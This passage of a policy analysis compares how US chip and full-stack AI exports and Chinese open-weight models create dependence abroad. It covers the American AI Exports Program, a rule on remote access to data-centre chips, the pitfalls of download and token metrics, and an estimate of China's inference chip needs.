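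On this evidence, selling H200s today would do more to relieve China's shortage than to keep the country dependent. Huang's argument will be stronger if Huawei's factories catch up with demand, because imports would then compete directly with Huawei's chips. But by then Chinese developers will have moved more of their code away from Nvidia.

### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program is the US government's main effort to win foreign users for American AI. The Commerce Department launched it in October 2025 (Edwards, 2026, *Commerce Dept Solicits Proposals for AI Exports Program*). It asks groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a "full-stack" package with everything needed to run AI, so that a government without much expertise can buy a working system instead of choosing each part.

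According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, a standing group of companies has to supply five layers: hardware, systems for preparing data, models, security, and applications for a field such as health or education. The government presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51 percent of the hardware, by value, is of US origin. Companies could also form a group for a single deal and supply only the layers it requires. In return, the government may introduce them to foreign officials, review their export licences sooner and give them priority for federal loans.

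A full-stack package could create stronger ties than a chip sale, because a buyer replacing one layer would have to make the replacement work with the other four. That difficulty could also put buyers off.

By mid-November 2026, just over a year after the launch, the Commerce Department had chosen its first 33 packages, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). It planned to let companies apply for specific foreign deals from 30 November. The packages are approved offers, so their number doesn't show how many chips or models anyone has bought. The department is also setting up an office that the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) calls the main national gateway for such exports.

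A signed deal would not prove that the programme worked. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme may become a way to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If a Gulf state that already wanted Nvidia chips buys them through the programme, the United States gains almost nothing. The programme's rules reflect this concern by favouring markets where American help could decide whether a buyer chooses an American or a Chinese supplier. Evidence of success would be a buyer that was close to choosing Huawei but changed its mind because of a loan or a faster licence.

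The November rule on data centres complicates this effort. It requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers likely routes for diverting chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The rule makes the programme's faster licence review more valuable, but local companies may respond to the difference in treatment by looking for another supplier.

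### Chinese open-weight models abroad

China can't yet export many chips because it doesn't have enough for itself. Its companies have instead released open-weight models. According to Rhodium Group, these appeal to users because they offer most of the ability of the best closed models at a fraction of the cost, users can run them on their own computers, and nobody can take them away. Even in the United States, companies are moving routine tasks to cheap open-weight models and saving expensive models for the hardest work.

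The fear of losing access became more concrete in 2026, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, within days of its launch, after someone found a way around its safeguards. According to Rhodium Group, the suspension involved US export controls and affected every user. Users of an open-weight model would have kept a working copy, and the suspension strengthened the view in other countries that relying on a closed American model puts their independence at risk.

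It is much harder to say how many people abroad use Chinese models, because the available numbers count different things.

| Measure | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Copies taken from a public website | Automated tests can download the same model every day, while one copy can serve millions of people |
| Derived models | Published versions that other developers have adapted | Many are experiments that nobody uses, and companies keep their own versions private |
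| Tokens | Word fragments that a model reads or writes for its users | A hosting service can count only the requests that pass through it |

For example, one company might download a model every night to test a product with no customers, while a bank might download another model once and use it to answer ten million letters. Over a year, download counts would make the first model look 365 times as popular. Tokens come closest to measuring actual use, but they are hardest to count in the cases that matter here, because an organisation that runs a model on its own computers for the sake of independence doesn't report its use to anyone. City News Service puts China's domestic use at about 500 trillion tokens a day, but that figure measures how much the Chinese use AI, not how far their models have spread.

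Wide adoption also benefits the maker of an open-weight model less than it would benefit a chip company. Foreign users of DeepSeek's V4 don't have to pay DeepSeek or send it any data, so their use may not help the company improve its models at all. China gains some influence, because developers who have adapted one version have a reason to try the next, and because users also get the model's habits and political omissions. But users who find a better model can download that one too.

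### Data centres and models

The two countries' exports therefore create different ties. A data centre takes years to plan and build, and its owner usually signs long contracts for electricity and borrows against the income it expects from customers. Cloud companies typically spread the cost of their chips over about five or six years. If a government spreads the cost of $600 million of chips over five years and wants to change supplier after two, it still has $360 million to recover, less whatever it gets by selling the old chips. It may also owe money to lenders who agreed to the original plan.

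Many suppliers accept requests in the same format, so a developer can switch models by changing little more than an address and a model name in the program. Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud were offering DeepSeek's V4 within hours of its release. Testing and rebuilding the work that depends on a model takes far longer, as the Pentagon found when it removed Claude, but a user who plans for a switch can keep most of that work independent of any one model.

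| Export | What keeps the user | What the supplier's government can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Loans, contracts, and code written for the chips | Refuse new chips, and restrict some uses of installed ones |
| Closed model | Prompts and workflows that staff have tested | Cut off access at once |
| Open-weight model | Adapted versions and staff experience | Withhold future versions, but not the copy already in use |

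The American government's power over installed chips is new. Under the November rule, the owner of a foreign data centre needs permission before it starts selling Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing, even if the chips have been there for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this as a way to stop companies from getting around existing controls. Foreign buyers can also see from the rule that Washington may change what they can do with equipment they already own. An early sale of chips can therefore give the United States lasting influence, but using that influence gives the buyer a reason to choose another supplier when the chips wear out.

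Chips are also only part of what a country needs for AI. Rhodium Group divides the technology behind AI into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and argues that American policy focuses on the few in which the United States is strong. China leads in making batteries, magnets and many connected devices, and it is trying to set technical standards for the next generation of mobile networks. A factory that installs Chinese robots and wireless equipment might keep them longer than its AI chips. Rhodium Group adds that China's strategy works only if other countries leave their markets open to Chinese equipment, which they may not do.

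### Models without enough chips to run them

A state with a good model may still lack the computing power to use it widely, because every answer requires some. Developers pay for training once, but the cost of running a model rises with the number of users and the length of their tasks. AI agents make the shortage worse, since one agent can work for hours and produce far more text than a person would read.

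Processing China's 500 trillion tokens a day on DeepSeek's V4 would take about 1.4 million chips, nearly twice as many as Huawei hoped to make of its main chip in 2026. This estimate assumes that each chip manages 300 trillion useful operations a second. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter to process a token, and V4 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, so each token takes about 74 billion operations. Five hundred trillion tokens a day is 5.8 billion a second. The real number of chips may be quite different, because many requests go to smaller models and demand varies during the day, but it would double if use doubled and nothing else changed.

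The Chinese government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 percent of the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets are vague, but meeting them would take far more inference than China does now, while its laboratories also want chips to train new models. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Chinese companies can respond with smaller, more efficient models, which is one reason they have become so good at making them.

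Foreign users of Chinese models do not depend on China's supply of chips, because they run the models on their own chips. DeepSeek published V4 in standard formats that also work with software built on Nvidia's CUDA. A ministry in Brazil could therefore run a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware, and it would need more American chips as more people used the model.
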